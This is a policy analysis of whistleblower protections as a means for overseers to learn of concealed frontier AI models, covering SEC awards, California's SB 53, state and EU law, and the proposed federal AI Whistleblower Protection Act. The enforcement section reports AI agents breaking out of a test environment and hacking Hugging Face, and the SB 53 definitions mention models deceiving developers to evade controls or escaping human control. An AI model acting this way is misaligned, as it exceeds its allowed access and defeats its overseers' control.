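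| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Total awards | Recipients | Average award | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | 348 |

Annual totals vary a lot because a few awards account for most of the money. In fiscal 2023, awards of $279 million and $104 million in two cases made up almost two thirds of the total. A lower total in a year without a very large case therefore doesn't necessarily mean that policy has changed.

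Outten & Golden also mention a new administration's priorities and a 17 percent cut in the SEC's staff as reasons for the fall in 2025. A lack of money did not cause it, since the fund the SEC uses for awards, which it fills with penalties from violators, still held about $319 million at the end of the year. The SEC paid out about $170 million that year, far more than it newly awarded, because most of the payments were for awards it had made in earlier years.

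The SEC denied all 24 of the whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025), according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August 2026, Wang had counted $88 million in awards, of which nearly 90 percent went to three people, while 14 people received less than $500,000 each. These figures give an average award of more than $3 million, well above the year before. Wang described the average as a historic low, but the figure behind that description is a median that leaves out the largest awards.

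*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) puts the year's final awards total at more than $158 million for 65 people, so roughly $70 million of it came after early August. Smoak still considers the SEC stingier than it used to be.

Most of the people who comment on these figures have an interest in them. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, told Wang that small awards and overly technical denials are self-defeating. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a lawyer for whistleblowers, saw reason for "cautious optimism." Law firms in this field earn fees from awards, so they have reason to want larger ones and to reassure potential clients that the program still works.

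The decline in enforcement may matter more for future awards than the SEC's attitude to claims. In fiscal 2026 the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion, its lowest total in decades, and a separate case had already satisfied $235 million of that. Even if the SEC collected the other $860 million in full and all of it came from cases based on whistleblower tips, awards in those cases would total between $86 million and $258 million. The true figure will be much lower because many cases involve no whistleblower. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in the agency's announcement of the results (2026) that enforcement actions and financial remedies are not the only or most telling measures of its work. But they determine whether someone who risks her career on a tip can receive an award.

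### Evidence that rewards help

When drafting Dodd-Frank, the Senate banking committee reasoned that the program should reward whistleblowers amply because they risk "career suicide." The program's success depends on whether whistleblowers improve enforcement, whether money makes more of them come forward, and whether the risk of being reported deters fraud.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) studied whistleblowers' effect on enforcement by matching US government records of employees' allegations to enforcement actions over financial misrepresentation. In cases with a whistleblower, penalties were about $93 million higher for the company and more than $56 million higher for its employees. Executives responsible for the fraud received prison sentences about 27 months longer, and regulators began proceedings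 sooner.

These differences are large, but they may partly reflect which frauds employees report. If employees are more willing to report especially serious or well-documented frauds, the penalties in those cases would have been higher anyway. The economists adjusted for differences between cases, but only those they could measure. Most of the cases also predate the SEC's first award, in 2012. The study is therefore good evidence that whistleblowers help investigators, but it provides little evidence about whether paying whistleblowers leads more people to report.

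In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act. Where whistleblowers had more to gain, they filed more suits. The government also investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled.

The last two results are the most informative. The government joined a larger share of suits when rewards were higher. If higher rewards had mainly attracted people with weak claims, the number of suits would have risen but that share would have fallen, because government lawyers would have rejected the additional suits. The finding also fits the large share of health-care frauds that employees exposed in Dyck and colleagues' sample. However, unlike False Claims Act whistleblowers, SEC whistleblowers can't go to court themselves if the government declines to pursue the case,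 so their reward depends entirely on what the SEC decides to do.

Deterrence is harder to study because the Dodd-Frank program covered all companies at once, leaving no untouched group for comparison. But some states already had their own false claims acts, and a company whose shares were held by such a state's pension fund could already face a whistleblower suit if it deceived investors. The new program changed less for these companies than for others. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares the two groups before and after 2010 and estimates that the program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies.

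Of every 100 companies that would otherwise have committed fraud, between 78 and 88 would still have done so. This is a substantial effect for a program funded by penalties, but it leaves most of the fraud in place. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed similar paths if Congress had never passed the act. In *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?*, Wiedman and Zhu (2023) studied a milder form of misconduct, choosing accounting methods that flatter a company's profits, which may be legal. They also found evidence of deterrence, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a single way of measuring bad accounting.

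The SEC's recent figures are only weak evidence against rewards. Total awards fell by 90 percent between fiscal 2023 and 2025, yet the number of tips rose by half, when it should have fallen if people report for money. But an employee considering a tip may not follow annual award totals, and she may care more about the largest possible award than about last year's average. The number of tips is also a poor measure of how much useful information the SEC receives.

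### Weak tips, mercenary tips and private lawyers

Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025. They had sent more than 14,000 of roughly 24,980 the year before, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*. Excluding their tips, the total rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000, compared with 8 percent in the official totals. Even this increase may not mean that more people have useful information, because AI tools make it easier to write a convincing tip whether or not the writer knows anything. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that lawyers for whistleblowers see AI causing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually produce compelling cases.

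Every weak tip takes up time that staff could spend on a good one. Barring people who file frivolous award claims helps only a little, because staff have already read their tips by then. But the SEC doesn't need most tips to be good. If reading 1,000 tips costs $1 million in staff time and one of them exposes a $50 million fraud, the reading is worthwhile even if the other 999 are worthless. The danger is that staff read so quickly that they miss the good one, as the SEC did with repeated warnings about Madoff. An overseer of AI labs would probably receive far fewer tips, because far fewer people work at the labs than invest in the stock market.

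Another worry is that rewards attract mercenary whistleblowers. An employee who finds a $5 million fraud could wait for it to reach $50 million, since that would likely bring larger sanctions and so a larger award. The SEC therefore reduces awards for unreasonable delay. It made eight such reductions in fiscal 2025, up from three the year before, so delay does happen, although the whistleblowers may have waited out of fear rather than greed. Waiting is also risky, because a colleague may report first. That risk is much smaller when three people know about the misconduct than when 300 do, so a program for projects that few people know about would need a stronger penalty for delay.

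A whistleblower's motives matter more when a case rests on her word than when investigators can check what she tells them. If the accountant wants only money but the fake contracts are where she said they would be, the SEC can still prove its case. If her word is the main evidence, a defense lawyer can tell the jury that she stands to earn $6 million from a conviction. Documents, dates and the names of other witnesses reduce this problem.

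In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, the legal scholar Alexander Platt (2023) argues that the SEC has in effect handed much of the work of sorting tips to private lawyers. These lawyers usually take a share of the award as their fee, so they choose clients whose cases seem likely to pay. Using records he obtained from the government, Platt found that a disproportionate share of the awards went to clients of a small number of lawyers who regularly handle such cases, including former SEC officials. He objects that these lawyers perform a public function with almost no transparency or accountability. Because the SEC hides the names of whistleblowers and companies, outsiders cannot easily tell whether these lawyers succeed because of connections or because they bring better cases.

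Lawyers also help an agency that receives 27,000 tips by discarding weak claims and organizing the evidence in strong ones, and a lawyer who has worked at the SEC knows what its staff need. People can still send a tip without a lawyer if they give their names. These are reasonable replies to part of the criticism, but not to Platt's complaint about secrecy. The cases lawyers want also aren't necessarily the cases the public needs. A lawyer on a percentage fee looks for large, collectible sanctions. Concealing a dangerous AI model might carry a small fine, which would give such a lawyer little reason to take the case, however serious the danger.

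### What carries over to AI labs

Securities law is mainly about what companies tell investors. A lab that sells shares, even privately, cannot legally deceive the buyers about something important to them. If thieves steal a lab's most valuable model and the lab's leaders tell investors that nothing happened, an employee could report that to the SEC. But a lab could tell its investors about a model and conceal it only from its overseer. That would not deceive the investors, who might be pleased that the lab was ahead of its rivals.

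The link to securities law would be stronger if another law made the concealment illegal and imposed a large penalty. The lab's investors would then want to know that it was risking that penalty, and failing to tell them could be a securities violation, much as Sotheby's misled its shareholders by hiding its price-fixing. The SEC would still have to choose to pursue the case. Legal 500 cites Cornerstone Research's finding that less than 7 percent of the SEC's stand-alone actions in fiscal 2026 targeted public companies and their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013.

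A separate reward program for AI would need its own source of money. Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty works when the typical penalty is large. If the penalty for leaving a model off a list were $1 million, an award of 10 to 30 percent would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might be less than an engineer would lose by leaving a well-paid job. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing, because sanctions have to exceed $1 million. An overseer may also want a tip to lead to an inspection or a halt to training, neither of which brings in money. Congress could instead pay fixed awards from a budget, with amounts based on how dangerous the hidden activity was rather than how much the lab paid. Officials would then have to assign a dollar value to that danger, which is harder than taking a percentage of a fine.

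The SEC's protections would be easier to copy than its rewards. A ban on agreements that stop employees from talking to an overseer costs the government little and doesn't depend on collecting a penalty, as rewards do. The SEC's own ban, Rule 21F-17, covers only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, so an engineer who wants to tell another agency about a hidden model needs a law that covers AI.

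## Whom do California's SB 53 and other laws in force protect?

California law protects any employee of an AI lab who tells a government agency that the lab has broken the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also protects a smaller group of safety staff who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Contractors have much weaker protection, and nobody has specific protection for telling a journalist. SB 53 doesn't require labs to give the state a list of their models, so an employee who wants to report a hidden model first has to work out whether hiding it was illegal.

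### Which labs the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

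*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and classes only OpenAI as large. This count is a minimum, because labs don't have to publish how much computing power they use. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, describes Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. Google's revenue is far above the threshold for large developers, so it qualifies if any of its models used more than 10^26 operations in training.

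A company could become a frontier developer by starting a secret training run, and only its own staff would know. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions every year. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify that a company qualifies.

### What a lab must tell the state about an internal model

When a frontier developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add a summary of the risks. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that only the lab's staff use needs no report. Lending a model to outside safety testers doesn't count as deployment either.

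SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of its models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

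Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This doesn't require the developer to assess every model. If the lab with the unlisted fourth model assesses that model's risks in May and leaves the assessment out of its July summary, it has broken the law and could owe a penalty of up to $1 million. But if the lab never assesses the model, it breaks the law only if it has violated its own framework or made a misleading statement about the risks.

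The framework has to cover how the lab reviews risks when it decides to use a model "extensively internally," but the law doesn't define "extensively." An employee would find it hard to show that the lab had violated a vaguely worded framework. These duties don't apply to a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

Labs can legally keep some incidents secret. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Otherwise, a lab could keep the theft from the state, as long as it made no misleading statement about its security. Secret government work may also fall outside the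 law, since SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a lab's contract with a federal agency.

### Who may report what, and to whom

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. According to the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of state or federal law, but she doesn't have to be right. She can report it to any government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

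SB 53 gave labs new duties, so their employees have new violations to report. LawAI considers this the law's major success. A lab that ignored its own safety framework in 2024 may have broken no law, so an engineer who told an official about it might have had no protection. An engineer who does the same now is protected if the lab is a large frontier developer.

SB 53 adds protection for covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." They can report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk, even if no violation is involved. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, but the list omits the Office of Emergency Services. A covered employee is still protected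 if she reports a violation there, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, but she has no clear protection if she reports only a danger.

It isn't clear who counts as a covered employee, and a court may eventually have to decide. For this purpose, a critical safety incident can be theft of or tampering with model weights that causes injury or property damage, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that causes injury. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

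SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from using a contract to stop a covered employee from making any of these reports, including those that section 1102.5 protects. For everyone else, section 1102.5 forbids rules and policies that prevent reporting, but it doesn't mention contracts.

Section 1102.5 also has an exception that SB 53's own protection lacks: it doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. A lab could argue that the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret and that it fired an engineer for revealing that secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her immunity from trade secret claims if she told an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't stop the lab from firing her.

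### The anonymous channel inside the lab

A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously within the company if they believe in good faith that the lab has violated SB 53 or that its activities present a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Every month, the lab must tell the employee how its investigation is going and what it has done in response, so it needs a way to reply to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as a web page that she can open with a case number. At least once a quarter, the lab must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the employee accuses.

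This arrangement would help if a middle manager had hidden the fourth model from the board, because the directors would learn of the report within about three months. It would help less if the chief executive had ordered the project. Unless the employee knew this and accused him, he would receive her report along with the directors.

A covered employee who reports concerns about a model might not stay anonymous. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a lab from trying to identify the person who sent a report, and if only six covered employees know about the model, the lab has few suspects. If the lab identified and punished her, she might lose a retaliation claim, because that requires reasonable cause, while using the reporting channel requires only a good-faith belief.

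LawAI thinks employees outside the covered group would also have legal protection if they used this channel to report a violation. But it isn't clear that a lab has to give them access, and keeping them out would make the remaining users easier to identify.

### What a whistleblower can recover

According to National Law Review, if a lab fires a covered employee after she reports it to the attorney general, she can sue over the retaliation herself, whereas only the attorney general can sue over the lab's other violations of SB 53. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees whose managers never wrote down the real reason for the firing.

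She can also ask the court for a temporary order, perhaps to keep her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the firing would discourage her colleagues from reporting, and the order stays in force if the lab appeals.

Lawyers disagree about whether she could also recover lost pay. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, while LawAI believes she could win damages. The statute doesn't list damages, but its remedies add to those under other state laws. If she reported a violation, she could also rely on section 1102.5. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) notes that Californians can already sue when an employer fires them for a reason contrary to public policy. A covered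 employee who reported a danger but no violation probably runs the greatest risk of recovering no lost pay, since section 1102.5 wouldn't help her.

Under section 1102.5, an employer can also owe a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation to each employee it retaliated against. California does not offer awards like the SEC's for tips that lead to successful cases.

### Four people who know about the fourth model

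In the earlier example, a lab assessed its fourth model in May and left the assessment out of its July summary. Assuming the lab is a large frontier developer and the model is above the 10^26 threshold, the table shows whether California's whistleblower laws would protect each of four people from retaliation if they reported the omission.

| Insider | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | Journalist |
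|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk researcher | Yes, under SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No |
| Infrastructure engineer | Yes, under section 1102.5, if she has reason to suspect the omission | Same as for the attorney general | No |
| Contract red-teamer | Doubtful if self-employed, better if a company employs him | Same as for the attorney general | No |
| Cloud provider's technician | Yes, from her own employer, if she has reason to suspect the omission | Same as for the attorney general | No |

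The researcher has the strongest position because assessing such risks is her job. She may have written the missing assessment herself, and comparing a copy of it with the July summary would show the violation.

The infrastructure engineer knows the model exists because she keeps it running, but she may never have seen the summary. The lab submits it confidentially, the state exempts it from public records requests, and only officials who need the information can read it. She is protected only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law, and knowing about the model isn't enough. She might have reasonable cause if a colleague on the safety team told her that the July summary covered only three models. LawAI expects labs to tell their employees when they have reported an incident, so that employees don't call the attorney general needlessly. A lab hiding a model would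 have no such reason to share its summaries.

The legal protection of a red-teamer, who attacks the model to find weaknesses, depends on who employs him. If he is self-employed, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 clearly protects him, although LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one lab over a long period could argue in court that he is an employee. If a staffing agency employs him, section 1102.5 bars the agency from retaliating against him and may bar the lab too, because the law covers some companies that use another firm's workers. If he works for a company that tests AI models, his employer can't legally punish him for reporting, but the lab can stop giving that company work. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation companies from retaliation.

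The cloud technician works for the company that owns the data center. Section 1102.5 covers reports about violations by other companies, so she can report the lab's. But she probably sees only that a customer is using thousands of chips, and she can't learn anything about the lab's risk summaries from that. LawAI explains that California's law also covers only people whose employment contracts fall under it. A lab's data centers may be in other states, and a technician in Texas, for example, would probably need to rely on a different law.

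None of the four is explicitly protected for going to a journalist, even if the danger is imminent. The researcher would lose her strong position if she gave the same information to a reporter instead of the attorney general.

Now suppose the lab never assessed the fourth model and its framework doesn't clearly require an assessment. The researcher can still go to the attorney general if she reasonably believes the model presents a specific and substantial danger. The engineer can't rely on section 1102.5, because she has no violation to report. If the model is merely powerful and secret, the researcher may have no protection either. An overseer might want to know about such a model long before anyone can show it is dangerous.

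### How the covered group became so narrow

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments between September 2 and September 5, 2025, limited the group to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. This excluded contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by an expert panel, had recommended protecting them.

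Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the Public Press that companies feared the exposure of trade secrets, and that wider protection would let more people abuse it. The worry about trade secrets makes more sense for leaks to the public than for tips to the attorney general. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and officials who pass such reports to other parts of government must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. The legislature could have given contractors the same limited right to report without letting them publish anything.

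Under SB 53, covered employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and such a risk can exist before anyone is hurt. The statute therefore doesn't support the Public Press's other claim, that employees who report a problem before harm occurs aren't protected. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list determines which jobs are covered, not what employees may report. LawAI reads the law the same way.

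A stronger criticism of SB 53 is that its threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. Taken literally, the threshold excludes a danger that a covered employee expects to cause 49 deaths in one incident, unless she also expects enough serious injuries or property damage. She may also have trouble estimating the toll of an accident that has never happened. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball." That overstates the problem, because the employee needs reasonable cause rather than proof, but a cautious lawyer might still advise her to keep quiet.

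The list of incidents leaves another gap because a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a lab's leaders secretly directed a model to attack their rivals, a covered employee might have to rely on section 1102.5, under which she could report the attack as a crime. Her protection would be less certain if the leaders had built the system but not yet broken any law with it.

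LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty "meagre." A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. The cost of losing a retaliation suit, including the employee's legal fees, may deter a lab more. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton University, says that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which can send a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

Despite these complaints, LawAI considers SB 53 a partial success. Any employee can now report a false statement about a lab's catastrophic risks or a large developer's failure to follow its framework, and neither report has to meet the 50-death threshold. The critics focus mainly on employees who report a danger, to whom the law does offer less than it first appears to. The right to report violations is probably more useful to an overseer looking for concealed models, but it depends on labs having clear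 duties to disclose those models.

Even a protected report may not lead to action. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. Cal OES runs a portal, which its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as a confidential way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. A tip about an undisclosed internal model doesn't fit the portal's incident form well. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

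### Enforcement in 2026

California's most prominent case against an AI lab in 2026 began with an incident rather than a missing document. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, then sued the company on November 16. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

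The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. SB 53 would be hard to apply to the attack. Under that law, a cyberattack that hurts nobody and falls short of catastrophic harm counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The older laws let the attorney general act without proving that.

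They also make tips more useful to the Attorney General. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office asked anyone with information about the incident, or similar incidents and risks, to come forward, and it repeated the request when it filed the lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about other attacks. An insider might be able to answer such questions. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who gives information to a public body's investigation if she reasonably believes that it reveals a violation of any state or federal law. She doesn't need to be a covered employee or to show that SB 53 applies.

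From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report, with anonymized and combined information, on the tips he has reviewed from covered employees. This should be the first official indication of how often safety staff use SB 53. It may leave out tips from other employees and contractors, so the infrastructure engineer's report might not be counted. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its own annual report on critical safety incidents, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the same date for the first one.

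### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that takes effect in January 2027, relies on the state's existing law to protect whistleblowers, according to the Public Press. That law protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." LawAI notes that it covers contractors, and that significant harm to a single person can qualify as such a danger. If the fourth model were dangerous but the lab had broken no rule, the infrastructure engineer and the contract red-teamer would both be better protected under New York law than under California's. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety in good faith.

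The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers current employees, former staff and contractors, and LawAI points out that it extends to family members. California's section 1102.5 also bans retaliation against an employee because of a relative's report, but SB 53 adds no such protection for reports of catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the Act, from August 2026 under the original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool that lets insiders report anonymously.

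The directive can even protect someone who goes to the press, if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger. But it protects reports of breaches of the law, and many of the AI Act's duties begin only when a company puts a model on the European market. An engineer who reports a model that has never left the lab may therefore struggle, like her colleague in California, to identify which rule the lab has broken.

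## What would the proposed federal bills add?

The main proposal, US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country who report a serious danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. It wouldn't require labs to disclose their models, so an engineer who reports a model that is secret but not clearly dangerous might still have no protection. Congress had not passed it by the start of December 2026. A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require labs under federal law to disclose information, but it could displace parts of SB 53. A third would pay for tips about smuggled AI chips.

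### What an insider could report

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as S. 1792 in May 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of the House version, H.R. 3460, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). The bill would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation."

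An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology that matches or exceeds the state of the art. An engineer could report that dozens of people share one password to the server holding a model's weights, even if nobody has stolen them. Under SB 53, by contrast, even the theft of weights may not count as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt.

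Under the bill, an AI violation can be a breach of any federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger does not have to meet a threshold of 50 deaths, and it can come from a model that never leaves the lab. LawAI considers the protection for reporting such dangers to be the bill's most important feature.

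*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal employees have been able to report a "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and that courts have not required them to foresee a catastrophe. It then imagines that an OpenAI employee had realized beforehand that the company's agents could break out of their test environment and reach Hugging Face. If she had warned a government agency, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. S. 1792 probably would have, as long as OpenAI had not dealt with the problem.

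Under that condition, an employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the lab responded badly, while the lab could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defense. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, July 2026), a longer list of amendments by the same three researchers and a fourth, recommends deleting the words about an appropriate response. No other federal whistleblower law has them, and the bill doesn't define them.

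The bill softens this by requiring only that the whistleblower reasonably believe the lab's conduct was an AI violation. If the lab held one meeting about a dangerous model and changed nothing, an engineer could reasonably believe that its response was inadequate. But if she calls the government on the day she discovers the danger, the lab hasn't had a chance to respond, and its lawyers could argue that there was no failure for her to report. A cautious employee might therefore tell her managers first, which would warn a lab that was hiding something.

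### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an "employer" as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. It sets no minimum revenue or amount of computing power, so it would apply to a small lab or a data center company as well as to OpenAI.

Insiders could report to the US attorney general, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill would also protect people who testify or assist in an investigation by Congress or an agency.

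This list leaves out some overseers. An inspector from an international treaty body isn't clearly a "regulatory official" under American law, and a private auditor isn't a government agency. The bill doesn't require a regulatory or law enforcement agency to be federal, so California's attorney general may qualify, but it's less clear that the state's Office of Emergency Services would. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to name state regulators and attorneys general explicitly.

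### Complaints, remedies and contracts

Under the bill, an engineer fired by a lab for telling a Senate committee about a dangerous model would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, and she hasn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill's burdens of proof come from an aviation safety law and are much the same as SB 53's.

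S. 1792 allows an employee to sue up to six years after the retaliation or three years after she learns the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever of the first two dates is later. But she must first complain to the Department of Labor. The aviation law allows only 90 days for that complaint, and S. 1792 doesn't set a different deadline, so an engineer who waited four months to complain might lose her right to sue.

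If a whistleblower wins her case under the bill, she gets her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. These remedies are clearer than those in SB 53, since lawyers disagree about whether that law would let her recover any lost pay. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no award for the tip itself.

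No contract could waive these rights, a rule SB 53 lacks. Even if the engineer had signed an agreement to take every dispute to a private arbitrator, she could still go to the Department of Labor.

### How the four insiders' positions would change

S. 1792 would add little for anyone who reported only that the lab had left its assessment of the fourth model out of its summary to California, because the omission violates state law and the bill covers violations of federal law. Gitau and colleagues propose adding violations of state AI laws. The larger changes concern reports of dangers and security lapses:

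- The catastrophic-risk researcher could report a danger that falls short of SB 53's threshold, and she would have a clear right to recover lost pay.
- The infrastructure engineer could report a danger without identifying a violation, which section 1102.5 doesn't let her do.
- The contract red-teamer would gain protection if he is self-employed and the lab pays him.
- The cloud provider's technician could rely on the bill in Texas as well as in California. She may know little about the model, but she could report that strangers can walk up to the servers.

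None of them would gain protection for talking to a journalist.

### Is hiding a model an "AI violation"?

Keeping a model secret usually isn't illegal, as long as no federal law requires the lab to disclose it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the review as voluntary, so a lab can decline without breaking the law. The request may never apply to a model that the lab doesn't plan to release.

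An engineer who wanted to reveal the fourth model would need another reason that the bill recognizes, such as the lab having lied to the government. It is generally a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federal agency about something important, so if the lab told officials that it had only three models, an employee who knew this could report a violation of federal law. But few employees may know what the lab told officials.

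Poor security would be another reason to report a secret model. An engineer can hardly report that thieves could steal the fourth model's weights without revealing that the model exists. This reason applies only if the model is near the state of the art and the lab guards it badly.

She could also report a danger. If hundreds of staff use the model without supervision and it can find and exploit flaws in other companies' software, she may reasonably believe that the lab hasn't responded appropriately to the danger. Her case is weak if she knows only that the model writes excellent code and that the lab has told nobody about it. The bill would do more to help an overseer learn about dangerous models than to help it compile a complete list of models.

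### Where the bill stands

S. 1792 has had broad support but made little progress. In its first weeks, 22 organizations wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year after Grassley introduced the bill, the legislative tracker BillTrack50 listed seven sponsors but no action beyond the referral to committee.

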